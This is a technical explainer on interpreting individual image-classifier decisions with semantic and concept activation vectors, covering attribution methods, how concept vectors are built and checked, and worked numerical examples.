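# Explaining a single neural network decision with semantic vectors in feature space

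## What is explained, and what a semantic vector is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "living room" or "zebra". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The settings of this arithmetic, called weights, come from training on many labelled pictures. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every step, but the steps are numbers without names. Semantic vectors attach names to some of them. Partway through the network, each picture has become a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. A semantic vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to one concept, meaning a property that people can name and recognise, such as stripes, wood or sofa. A set of these vectors can be used to estimate how much the sofa in a particular picture, as opposed to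 the wall or the table, raised the score for "living room".

### One image through a classifier

A network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In the networks discussed here, that function is mostly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The output is the unit's activation.

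Convolutional networks, a standard type for images, apply the same weights at every position of a grid laid over the picture, so each unit produces a small map of activations. Many of these networks average each map to a single number just before the last layer. The resulting list, with one number per unit, is the picture's activation vector, written a. The space with one axis per unit is feature space (some papers call it activation space). In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) built networks with 1,024 units at this stage, so every picture became a point in a 1,024-dimensional space.

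The last layer holds one list of weights for each class, the class weight vector w. The class score, or logit, is the dot product of w and a, plus a constant b:

score = w · a + b

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose the layer has only three units, the constants are zero and a picture gives a = (3, 4, 0). If the weight vector for "living room" is (1, 2, −2) and the one for "bedroom" is (2, 1, 2), the living-room score is 1×3 + 2×4 − 2×0 = 11 and the bedroom score is 2×3 + 1×4 + 2×0 = 10. The last operation, the softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of about 73% and 27%.

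The living room's probability depends on the competing classes as well as on the evidence for a living room. If the bedroom score had been 1, that probability would have been more than 99.99%, with the same activations and living-room weights. Explanations therefore usually start from the score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), for instance, uses the score before the softmax.

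The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a has length 5 and the living-room vector w has length 3. The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths, here 11 / (5 × 3), or about 0.73. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If every activation doubled, the score would double to 22, because the dot product reflects strength as well as direction. The cosine would stay at 0.73 because it reflects only direction. Dividing the dot product by the length of w only, 11 / 3, gives the distance that a extends along w. For a vector of length 1, the dot product is already that distance, which is a good reason to scale semantic vectors to length 1.

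### Why a direction and not a single unit

Some units respond to roughly one concept each, such as stripes or sofas. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a counting argument for why some networks must have polysemantic units. If a network encodes more properties than it has units, there cannot be a separate unit for each property, so some units must help encode several.

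*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that rotation alone, without crowding, can make a unit respond to several concepts. Suppose two units can have negative activations, and a strongly striped picture produces (3, 4) while a picture of stone produces (4, −3). The first unit responds to both pictures, with activations of 3 and 4, so it does not separate them. The dot product with the direction (0.6, 0.8) does, giving 5 for the stripes and 0 for the stone. The first unit responds to both because the concepts do not line up with the axes, not because of crowding. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against inferring crowding from polysemantic units alone. For explaining a decision, the cause matters less than the fact that a direction can separate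 concepts where a unit cannot.

Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, tested both single units and semantic vectors. They used VGG16, a well-known classifier, and 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For each picture, they picked the unit that its class activates most often and set it to 1.5 times the largest activation in the layer. The probability of the correct class changed by about one part in a million on average. They then multiplied the activation vector by a mask that kept the units with large entries in the class's semantic vector and zeroed the others, and the probability rose by 0.19. A randomly shuffled version of the same mask had almost no effect, so the size of the intervention does not explain the rise. I would not read too much into the contrast with the single unit, because changing one activation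 among thousands is a much smaller intervention than masking most of a layer. The concepts were also limited to the network's 1,000 output classes, and a clear direction for "zebra" does not guarantee one for "striped".

A semantic vector is a hypothesis about one concept in one layer, and it may be wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2021 experiment in which the inputs that most activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained unit. This counts against giving units a special status, but it also means that a coherent-looking set of examples is weak evidence that any direction represents a concept. Some properties also do not correspond to a single direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes recent work on interpretable features with a more complicated geometry.

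### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the model labeled a picture "living room", while a global explanation covers a class or the whole model. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) treats the distinction as a scale, since one can also explain a group of similar inputs together.

The three-unit example shows how much global and local explanations can differ. The third unit has a weight of −2 for "living room", and no weight in the list is larger in size, so a global explanation of the class should include it. But that unit's activation is zero in this picture, so it did not lower the score of 11. Since the weights are the same for every picture, they become a local explanation only when multiplied by this picture's activations.

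Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, offer a global measure of this kind, the fraction of pictures in a class for which a small step along the concept's direction would raise the class score. A value of 0.9 for stripes and "zebra" would mean that the step raises the score in nine zebra pictures out of ten, but we couldn't tell from it whether a particular picture is one of the nine. Kim and colleagues prefer global measures because explanations of two pictures from the same class can contradict each other. That is a fair objection to generalising from one case, but it is weaker when somebody needs to understand only that case, such as a doctor with a single scan.

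### The main attribution methods

An attribution method is any rule that divides a prediction among parts of the input or of a layer. Here f is the class score, xᵢ is one part, such as a pixel, and Rᵢ is the credit it receives.

The **gradient** is the rate at which the score changes when one part changes slightly and the rest stay fixed:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the gradient to draw a saliency map for one image and one class. A saliency map is an image that marks which pixels or regions mattered, and theirs is brightest where a small change in a pixel would change the class score most. Montavon, Samek and Müller square the gradient in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They observe that this method answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and not the more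 basic question of what makes it a car. In the three-unit example, with the activations as the parts, the gradient for "living room" is the weight vector (1, 2, −2), whatever the picture contains.

**Gradient times input** brings the picture back in:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

A part now gets credit only if it is present and the score responds to it. In the example, the credits are (3, 8, 0), which add up to the full score of 11. Montavon and colleagues show that the credits still add up to the score in deep ReLU networks if the units have no added constants.

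The rule breaks down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x receives no credit, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, compares the input with a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the way:

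Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x)

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method requires 20 to 300 evaluations of the network and a choice of baseline.

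**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the score at the output and hands it back one layer at a time. Unit j receives a share of the credit of each unit k above it, in proportion to what j fed into k:

Rⱼ = sum over k of (aⱼwⱼₖ / sum over i of aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

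Here wⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to unit k, and i runs over all the units that feed k. Montavon and colleagues compare the process to current in an electrical circuit, which divides at each junction without loss. One of several versions of the rule adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that this version gives the same result as gradient times input when ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity.

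**Class activation mapping** (CAM) works on the grid of the last convolutional layer. Let Aₖ(p) be the activation of unit k at grid position p. The map is

CAM(p) = sum over k of wₖAₖ(p)

It is the class score before the averaging step, position by position, and adding up the positions recovers the score apart from constants. This works only if the averaged maps feed straight into the last layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain existing networks to meet that condition, at a cost of 1–2% in classification performance in most cases. **Grad-CAM**, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, avoids the rebuilding. It replaces wₖ by αₖ, the average over all positions of the gradient of the score with respect to Aₖ(p), and keeps only the positive part:

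Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU(sum over k of αₖAₖ(p))

If a network already has the architecture CAM requires, αₖ equals wₖ up to a constant factor. Both maps are coarse, for example 14 by 14 cells in VGG networks, and must be enlarged to the size of the picture.

On the three-unit example, gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and LRP all return (3, 8, 0) because the score is a weighted sum. They can disagree when the function is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, which is the smaller one. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs on in every order and averages the results, attributes half to each. They concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The same difficulty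 arises when the parts are concepts instead of pixels.

### The gap that semantic vectors were meant to fill

For an image, all of these methods normally produce a heatmap, which shows where the network responded but not which property it responded to. If the map for "stone wall" is bright over the wall, the network may have responded to the stone, the cracks or the regular courses of blocks. The map would look much the same in each case. Zhang and colleagues call such an explanation implicit, since the viewer has to supply the reason. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures whose maps are bright on the ears to different degrees. It is hard to tell from these maps how much ears matter to "cat". *CE-FAM* (2025) and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still start from this complaint.

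Two groups proposed a remedy at about the same time. Kim and colleagues described the problem as translating between the network's vector space, whose axes are pixels and activations, and a human one, whose axes are concepts. Their concept activation vector is a direction in feature space that separates examples of a concept from random pictures. The user can choose any concept for which examples exist. They used the vector mainly for the global measure described above.

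In 2018, Zhou, Sun and colleagues moved to explaining single decisions in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. They wrote the class weight vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder, which splits each picture's score in the same way. For one living-room picture, wall accounted for 24.8% of the score, sofa for 9.3% and table for 6.25%, with 40.2% left unlabelled and the rest spread over other concepts. In another case, VGG16 labelled a crosswalk correctly, but the concept airplane was among the main contributors. A heatmap would have marked the region without revealing anything odd. The unlabelled part is a serious limit, averaging 65.9% for scene pictures on ResNet50, a deeper classifier, even with 660 concepts available.

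Gu and Tresp called their version a semantic vector, or SeVec, and computed it from how often each unit is active in pictures of the concept. They used it to attach texture and material words to individual predictions. For example, a stone wall was labeled "cracked" and "stone". The procedure also labeled a dalmatian's material as "plastic" because the list of materials contained nothing suitable for a dog, and Gu and Tresp mark that label as inappropriate. Even the good labels show less than the percentages do, because a picture can contain stone without the stone having raised the score.

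Later work still divides the score. For example, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) breaks down single predictions of ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, into concept contributions with a map for each. It reports that poorly learned directions degrade some of the explanations.

### The steps of the task

Explaining one decision in this way takes five steps.

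1. Choose a layer and find a semantic vector for each concept, usually from example pictures. The vectors together form the concept dictionary.
2. Run the picture through the network and project its activation vector onto each semantic vector. The resulting projection score measures how strongly the concept is present.
3. Compute each concept's contribution, the share of the class score that it accounts for in this picture. The part that no concept in the dictionary accounts for is the residual.
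4. Locate the contributions in the picture by drawing a separate concept map for each.
5. Test the explanation for faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network computed. One can, for instance, remove a concept from the activation vector and check whether the score falls by the amount that its contribution predicts.

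## Finding a vector for each concept

Explaining a decision in terms of concepts such as sofas and stone requires a direction in feature space for each concept. Most methods combine the activation vectors of example pictures of the concept into one vector. Whether the result represents only that concept depends on how the method combines the activation vectors, which other pictures it compares the examples with, and which layer the activations come from.

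### Building a SeVec

Gu and Tresp rely on earlier findings that the meaning of an activation vector depends mostly on which units are active and much less on how strongly. They therefore replace every positive activation with 1 and keep the zeros, so (3, 4, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0). The SeVec is the vector of length 1 with the largest sum of cosines to these binary patterns.

Finding it takes no trial and error. Divide each pattern by its length to get âᵢ, and let v be any candidate of length 1. The cosine of the two is then just their dot product, so the sum of the cosines is

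â₁ · v + â₂ · v + … = A · v = |A| cos θ

Here A is the sum of all the âᵢ, |A| is its length and θ is the angle between A and v. The sum is largest when θ is zero, so the SeVec is A / |A|.

Suppose three pictures of a concept produce these patterns in a layer with three units:

| Pattern | Length | Pattern divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
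| (1, 1, 1) | 1.732 | (0.577, 0.577, 0.577) |
| Sum | | (2.284, 1.284, 0.577) |

The sum has length 2.684, and dividing by it gives the SeVec, about (0.85, 0.48, 0.22).

Each entry is only roughly proportional to the unit's activation rate, the share of the concept's pictures in which the unit is active, though Gu and Tresp describe it as proportional. The rates here are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so the second and third entries should be 67% and 33% of the first, but they are 56% and 25%. They differ because each pattern is divided by its length, which gives every unit a smaller share when a picture activates many units. If every picture activated the same number of units, the entries would be exactly proportional to the rates.

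The recipe uses only pictures that contain the concept, so a unit that is active in almost every picture will have a large entry in every SeVec. The entries are also never negative, so a unit's activity cannot count as evidence against a concept.

A single vector also makes sense only if the patterns for a concept's pictures point in roughly the same direction. Gu and Tresp clustered the pictures of each concept and always found one cluster that held most of them. They measure spread as 1 minus the average cosine between the patterns and the SeVec, and the spread in the example above is about 0.11. Among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, "scale" has a large spread and "indigo bird" a small one. The network tends to be less accurate on classes with a larger spread (the correlation is −0.52). For a varied concept, the SeVec is an average that may not describe any one picture well.

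### Two problems with the masking test

The main quantitative evidence for SeVecs is the masking test described earlier. Gu and Tresp ran it in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, which has 4,096 units, and recorded these average changes in the probability of the true class:

| Change to the activations | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Boost the unit that the class activates most often | +0.000001 |
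| Boost a random unit | −0.0000007 |
| Keep only the units with large entries in the class's SeVec | +0.193 |
| Keep equally many units, chosen by shuffling the mask | +0.000004 |

The large effect is partly circular because the mask comes from the same class whose probability the test measures. For a zebra picture, the mask keeps the units that zebra pictures usually activate. Training has tuned the later layers to turn that pattern into a high zebra probability, so removing the other units should raise that probability almost automatically. The shuffled mask doesn't address this circularity. A more demanding test would apply a mask for stripes, made from pictures of striped cloth and wallpaper, and check the results against advance predictions of which classes should become more probable.

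The other problem is that Gu and Tresp keep only the units whose SeVec entries exceed 0.5, and at most three entries can. The SeVec has length 1, so the squares of its entries add up to 1, and the square of an entry above 0.5 is more than 0.25. A mask that kept three or fewer of the 4,096 units would erase nearly the whole layer, and it is hard to see how the true class could gain 19 percentage points from that. The threshold must apply to a rescaled vector, but Gu and Tresp do not state the rescaling. Anyone repeating the test would need to know it, because it affects which units pass. In the three-unit example, the raw SeVec has one entry above 0.5, but if we divide all the entries by the largest, we get (1, 0.56, 0.25), and two units pass.

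### Training a classifier

The concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues uses pictures both with and without the concept. A linear classifier learns weights v and a constant c that make v · a + c positive for pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and negative for random pictures, as far as possible. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary, and v is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

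The classifier separates the two sets by their differences, so a unit that is equally active in both gets little weight. The user can make the comparison more specific by replacing the random pictures with pictures of related concepts. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative vector. A relative vector for stripes, for example, might be trained on striped textures against dotted and meshed ones.

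However, a direction that separates two sets well can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a layer has two units, and the concept adds 1 to the first unit while brightness raises both units equally. Two pictures without the concept give (1, 1) and (3, 3), and two with it give (2, 1) and (4, 3). No threshold on the first unit separates the two sets, since its values are 1 and 3 without the concept and 2 and 4 with it. But subtracting the second unit from the first gives 0 for both pictures without the concept and 1 for both with it, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1), which cancels out the brightness. The concept moves the activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away.

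This can produce a false explanation. If a class score depends only on the second unit, adding the concept to a picture leaves the score unchanged. But a step along (1, −1) lowers the second unit and therefore the score, so the concept would appear to be evidence against the class.

### Difference of means and pattern-based vectors

An easy alternative is to subtract one average from another:

v = (mean activation vector with the concept) − (mean activation vector without it)

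In the two-unit example, the difference between the means is (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0), which is the correct direction. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the mean of all the pictures, with and without the concept, from the mean of those with it. This vector is shorter but points in the same direction, because the mean of all the pictures lies on the straight line between the other two means. Both formulas therefore give the same vector after scaling to length 1.

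Schmalwasser and colleagues found their method 46 times faster on average than training a support vector machine, the usual linear classifier. Speed matters because the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 produces 100,352 numbers per picture, and some recent models produce more than a million. The researchers also work out that the two methods should agree if both sets of activations follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread in every direction and the layer has many more units than there are example pictures. They call these assumptions strong, but the two methods' vectors were similar in practice. The two-unit example breaks the assumption about spread, since brightness varies much more than anything else.

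Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reach the same formula from another starting point. A classifier predicts the concept from the activations. They turn this around and predict each unit's activation from the concept label:

vⱼ = (covariance of unit j with the label) / (variance of the label)

A pattern-based vector contains one slope per unit, found by fitting a straight line to the unit's activation as a function of the concept label. When the label is yes or no, the vector equals the mean activation of examples with the concept minus the mean activation of examples without it.

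To test it, they needed to know the true direction, so they used three sets of images in which they could add or remove a concept: skin photographs with an inserted timestamp, hand X-rays with raised brightness, and synthetic birds with exchangeable parts. The difference between an image's activations with and without the concept gives the true direction for that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction than the classifier vectors were, but the classifier vectors better separated images with the concept from images without it.

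Pahde and colleagues also fine-tuned networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's vector, to stop the networks from using the timestamp as a shortcut. In VGG16, layer-wise relevance propagation assigned the timestamp a 0.62 share of the relevance without the penalty. The penalty reduced that share to 0.26 with the pattern-based vector, but only to 0.54 with the best classifier vector. In ResNet18, the share started at 0.30 and barely changed with either kind of vector, so a more accurate direction did not always make a practical difference.

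The results suggest that the choice of vector should depend on its use. Pahde and colleagues recommend considering a classifier vector for detecting whether a picture contains the concept, since it can subtract irrelevant variation. A difference of means or a pattern-based vector is the better default for measuring how the concept affects a class score.

The difference between the averages isolates the concept only if the two sets of pictures are balanced in everything else. If both pictures with the concept had been bright, at (4, 3), the difference would have been (4, 3) − (2, 2) = (2, 1), which is partly a brightness direction. Adding more bright pictures with the concept would not remove the brightness part.

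### When there are no yes-or-no examples

Some concepts, such as the size of a lesion or the roughness of a surface, vary by degree, and dividing them into "large" and "small" loses information. The formula of Pahde and colleagues also accepts a measured value as the label. For lesion size, each entry of the vector then shows how much the corresponding activation rises per unit of size. Alternatively, a regression can predict the size from the activations, and its weights serve as the vector. Schmalwasser and colleagues mention such regression concept vectors in medical imaging. Like a classifier's weights, these weights come from prediction, so they can also include a correction for irrelevant variation.

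Other concepts may have no suitable pictures. Some models, such as CLIP, learn from captioned pictures to place text and pictures in a shared space, with each text close to the pictures it describes. Language-guided methods use such a model to turn a phrase into a vector, then map that vector into the feature space of the network under study. This makes it easy to build a dictionary of several hundred words. But each vector depends on what the captions associate with the word and on how well the map transfers it, so it needs checking on real pictures before use.

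Unsupervised methods find candidate concepts from the activations alone, and the concepts are named afterwards. Clustering groups similar activation vectors and treats each group as a candidate concept. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT uses, looks for a few directions that can be added together in non-negative amounts to give the observed activations. For example, the activation vectors (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2) can be built from only two directions, because the third vector is the sum of the other two. The amounts for a picture show how much of each direction its activations contain.

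A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. It can learn more directions than the layer has units, which suits layers that encode more properties than they have units. Some methods also require that moving an activation vector along a direction change the prediction.

Unsupervised directions are most useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts matter. An analyst who tests only for stripes and hooves will not discover that a classifier relies on a watermark, but a factorisation might reveal it. Someone then has to look at the pictures that score highest on each direction and name the direction. Several names may fit equally well, and some directions may have no good name.

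### Choosing the layer

Each vector belongs to one layer. According to Pahde and colleagues' summary of earlier work, networks learn simple concepts, such as colours and edges, in early layers and more abstract ones, such as a plaster in a skin photograph, closer to the output. The class score is also easier to split into contributions at a late layer. If the score is w · a + b, the split takes only arithmetic, whereas an earlier layer has nonlinear operations between it and the score.

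The last layer before the class scores is therefore a sensible first choice for objects and materials, provided the concept passes the checks described below. If it fails them, the network may have discarded the concept by that layer, and an earlier layer is worth trying.

A vector for stripes in one layer of a network may not describe the same thing as a vector for stripes in another. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) treat two such vectors as equivalent if, for every picture, adding the earlier vector to the activations and running the network forward to the later layer gives the same result as adding the later vector directly. They prove that this can hold only if the calculation between the two layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with each step along the concept's vector, which is very unlikely in a real network. In ResNet50,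 they could not make the two results match even when they adjusted the later vector for that purpose. The stripe vectors did match better than vectors from random pictures, so they were related but not equivalent.

The choice of layer can change the conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues computed the TCAV score, Kim and colleagues' global measure of how often a step towards the concept raises the class score. In one late layer of ResNet50, the TCAV score suggested that stripes support "tiger" and "leopard", while in earlier layers it suggested that these classes were not sensitive to stripes. A classifier could detect stripes with more than 96% accuracy in all of these layers, so a missing concept does not explain the difference.

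They then measured how consistently layers agree on whether a concept's influence is positive or negative, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. The average was 0.87 across 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet50. Only 2% of cases were evenly split, but 14% scored 0.5 or less, meaning that the influence in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign to the rest. They recommend computing vectors in several layers. For a single decision, this means repeating the explanation in a neighbouring layer and treating a concept with caution if its contribution changes sign.

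### What else a vector can contain

A vector is named after the images used to find it, and those images usually share more than one property. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a synthetic image dataset in which they control the colour, texture and shape of every object. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When triangles were the only red objects, the cosine between the vectors became slightly positive. When every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated versions of the same vector.

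Even the weaker association produced a misleading TCAV score. In the collection where only triangles were red, a network learned to detect striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant. It correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red. The TCAV score for "red" was nevertheless high, because the "red" vector pointed partly towards "triangle". An explanation of one such image could therefore attribute to colour an effect that came from shape.

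Vectors for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines with one another. The vector for "red" therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green", so an image could score low on "red" because it also contained blue or green. A simple precaution is to compute the cosines between all the vectors in the dictionary and look for pairs that are more similar, or more opposed, than their meanings suggest.

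The choice of comparison pictures also affects what a vector means. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed vectors for features that dermatologists look for. With random skin pictures as the comparison, the classifiers behind these vectors were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. With pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%. For dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which have nothing to do with the disease, it was 80–90%. A dictionary built this way would represent these incidental features more accurately than the medical ones, and an explanation based on it could give them too much prominence for that reason alone.

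A vector can also encode where a concept appears in the example pictures. In a convolutional layer, a vector computed before averaging has separate entries for each grid position. If the stripes in the example pictures are always on the left, the vector will have large entries on the left and near-zero entries on the right. It will then hardly detect stripes on the right of a new picture. To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues compute the length of the vector's entries at each position and display the lengths as a small map, which should be roughly even.

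They also found that single vectors could favour certain positions even when the examples did not, and that this effect disappeared only in the average over many vectors. This matters more for explaining one decision than for a class-level average, because a single explanation often uses a single vector. Averaging the activations over all positions first, as many networks do before the last layer, removes the separate entries for each position and most of the problem. In ResNet50, this reduces 100,352 numbers to 2,048. The averaging discards position, but it can be recovered later when drawing a concept map.

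### Checking a vector before using it

The quickest way to check a vector is to sort pictures that weren't used to make it by their cosine similarity to it, then look at both ends of the list. Kim and colleagues did this with a vector for "CEO" and pictures of stripes. The three closest pictures showed pinstripes, as on suits and ties. With a vector made from pictures of female models, the closest pictures of neckties showed women wearing them. Sorting can thus reveal associations in the example pictures that aren't apparent from the concept's name.

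Gu and Tresp ran the same kind of check on SeVecs for 47 textures, 10 materials and 11 colours. The retrieved pictures showed the right textures and materials but not the right colours. They conclude that colour is not essential to such networks, and support this by showing that VGG16 and AlexNet, an older classifier, still perform well on grey pictures. But Kim and colleagues, using classifier vectors, found that red mattered for "fire engine" in other networks. The failure could also come from using a late layer, or from setting the activations to 0 or 1, which removes any information carried by their strength. Whatever the cause, vectors that fail to retrieve their concept should not go into the dictionary.

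A good-looking list is not proof, since a linear classifier can find some direction between almost any two sets of pictures when the layer has thousands of units. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, therefore propose a permutation test:

1. Draw a random sample, with repeats, from the example pictures, train a concept activation vector on it and measure how well it classifies pictures outside the sample.
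2. Shuffle the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the same pictures, train a vector on the shuffled labels and measure it in the same way. Do this ten times.
3. Repeat both steps for 100 random samples.
4. Count how often the shuffled vectors perform as well as the real ones or better. Accept the concept if the share is below 5%.

The 5% limit is too lenient when many concepts are tested. If a network encoded none of the 660 concepts in the dictionary of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, about 33 would still pass by chance. Schrouff and colleagues recommend a correction, such as dividing the limit by the number of concepts tested.

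Passing the test shows that the layer encodes the concept, but the network may not use it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and their colour was unrelated to the answer. The network reached 100% accuracy on new images, yet its layers encoded colour well enough for the colour vector to pass. Colour's TCAV score was also significant in two of the three layers. A vector that passes can therefore go into the dictionary, but passing doesn't show that the concept contributed to a decision.

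### How much a vector varies

The vector changes slightly with each new set of random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) measured this variation in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They kept the network and the concept pictures fixed, varied the number N of random pictures from 10 to 300, and computed 50 vectors at each N. The variance, summed over the vector's entries, fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, so doubling the number of random pictures roughly halves it. The rule held for images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, and they prove it for the common ways of computing the vector. In a comparison on tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time.

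Adding random pictures reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the random pictures. Concept pictures are usually scarcer. Broden, a labelled collection that many of these studies use, has about 50 per concept. If those 50 are unrepresentative, adding random pictures will produce a very stable vector that points in the wrong direction. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept, computed from different collections, had low cosine similarity. Computing the vector from two separate sources of concept pictures is therefore a better test than drawing more random pictures.

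Using more random pictures does not always stabilise the TCAV score. The score counts only whether each picture's sensitivity is positive or negative. If the true sensitivity is zero, tiny errors in the vector determine the sign, which stays random however small the errors become. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often stopped falling as the number of random pictures grew. For stable scores, they recommend splitting the random pictures into several groups, computing a vector from each and averaging the results.

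Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with this advice. They use all the pictures for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual score. For each picture, they estimate the sensitivity's standard deviation from how much the vector varies, divide the sensitivity by it, and convert the result into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. For example, a sensitivity of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a probability of about 69%, whereas the older method would count it as 1. With a suitable setting, the gradual score has the same average as the score from several groups and no larger variance. The proof assumes normally distributed errors, which is reasonable for large samples but less certain with 50 concept pictures.

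The disagreement hardly matters for explaining a single decision. The explanation depends on an accurate vector rather than a class-wide count, and both papers recommend using all the available pictures to compute one vector for that purpose. Schnoor and colleagues' probability is also useful because it applies to one picture at a time. The explanation should not present a concept with a probability near 50% as supporting or opposing the class.

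Retraining the network is a stricter test than drawing a new sample of pictures. A network retrained from a different random start may reach the same accuracy with its units in a different order and with different roles, so comparing the old and new vectors entry by entry is meaningless. One has to compute the vectors again in each network and compare how they behave, for instance whether they rank the same held-out pictures in a similar order. If the rankings differ, the explanation may still be correct for the original network, but it should not be generalised to other networks trained on the same data.

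## Measuring which concepts one input contains

Once the dictionary is ready, measuring a concept in a picture takes one dot product between the activation vector and the concept's semantic vector. Interpreting the result is harder, because a stripes score of 3 may be high, ordinary or low depending on other pictures' scores.

### Dot product and cosine

Suppose a layer has four units, and a picture of a zebra standing in grass gives the activation vector a = (3, 2, 4, 1). The dictionary contains three semantic vectors, each of length 1:

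| Concept | Semantic vector | Projection score (dot product) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.55 |
| Hooves | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.6×3 + 0.8×2 = 3.4 | 0.62 |
| Grass | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.73 |

The cosine is the projection score divided by the length of a, about 5.48. Since the divisor is the same for all three concepts, the two measures always rank the concepts within one picture in the same order, but they can give different orders when we compare pictures.

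The part of the activation vector at right angles to the semantic vector doesn't affect the dot product. For example, the fourth unit's activation could be 100 instead of 1 without changing any of the three scores.

Unlike the dot product, the cosine ignores overall strength, but it depends on what else is in the picture. If denser grass raised the third activation from 4 to 8, the stripes score would stay at 3, but the stripes cosine would fall from 0.55 to 0.34. The cosine is useful for finding pictures dominated by a concept. The dot product is better for explaining a class score, because the last layer also uses a dot product and so responds to strength.

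### How stripes raise the score for hooves

The hooves score of 3.4 consists of 1.8 from the first unit and 1.6 from the second. The first unit is also the stripes direction, so more than half of the hooves score comes from activation that also counts toward stripes. The cosine between the two semantic vectors is 0.6, so increasing the activation along the stripes direction by 1 adds 0.6 to the hooves score. A striped shirt with activations (5, 0, 0, 0) would get a hooves score of 3, almost as high as the zebra's.

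Such overlap is normal. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from perpendicular. Projecting a picture onto one of their relative vectors shows which of two concepts the picture is closer to. In the example, subtracting the stripes vector from the hooves vector gives (−0.4, 0.8). The dot product of a picture's vector with this difference is 0.4 for the zebra and −2 for the shirt, which separates them clearly.

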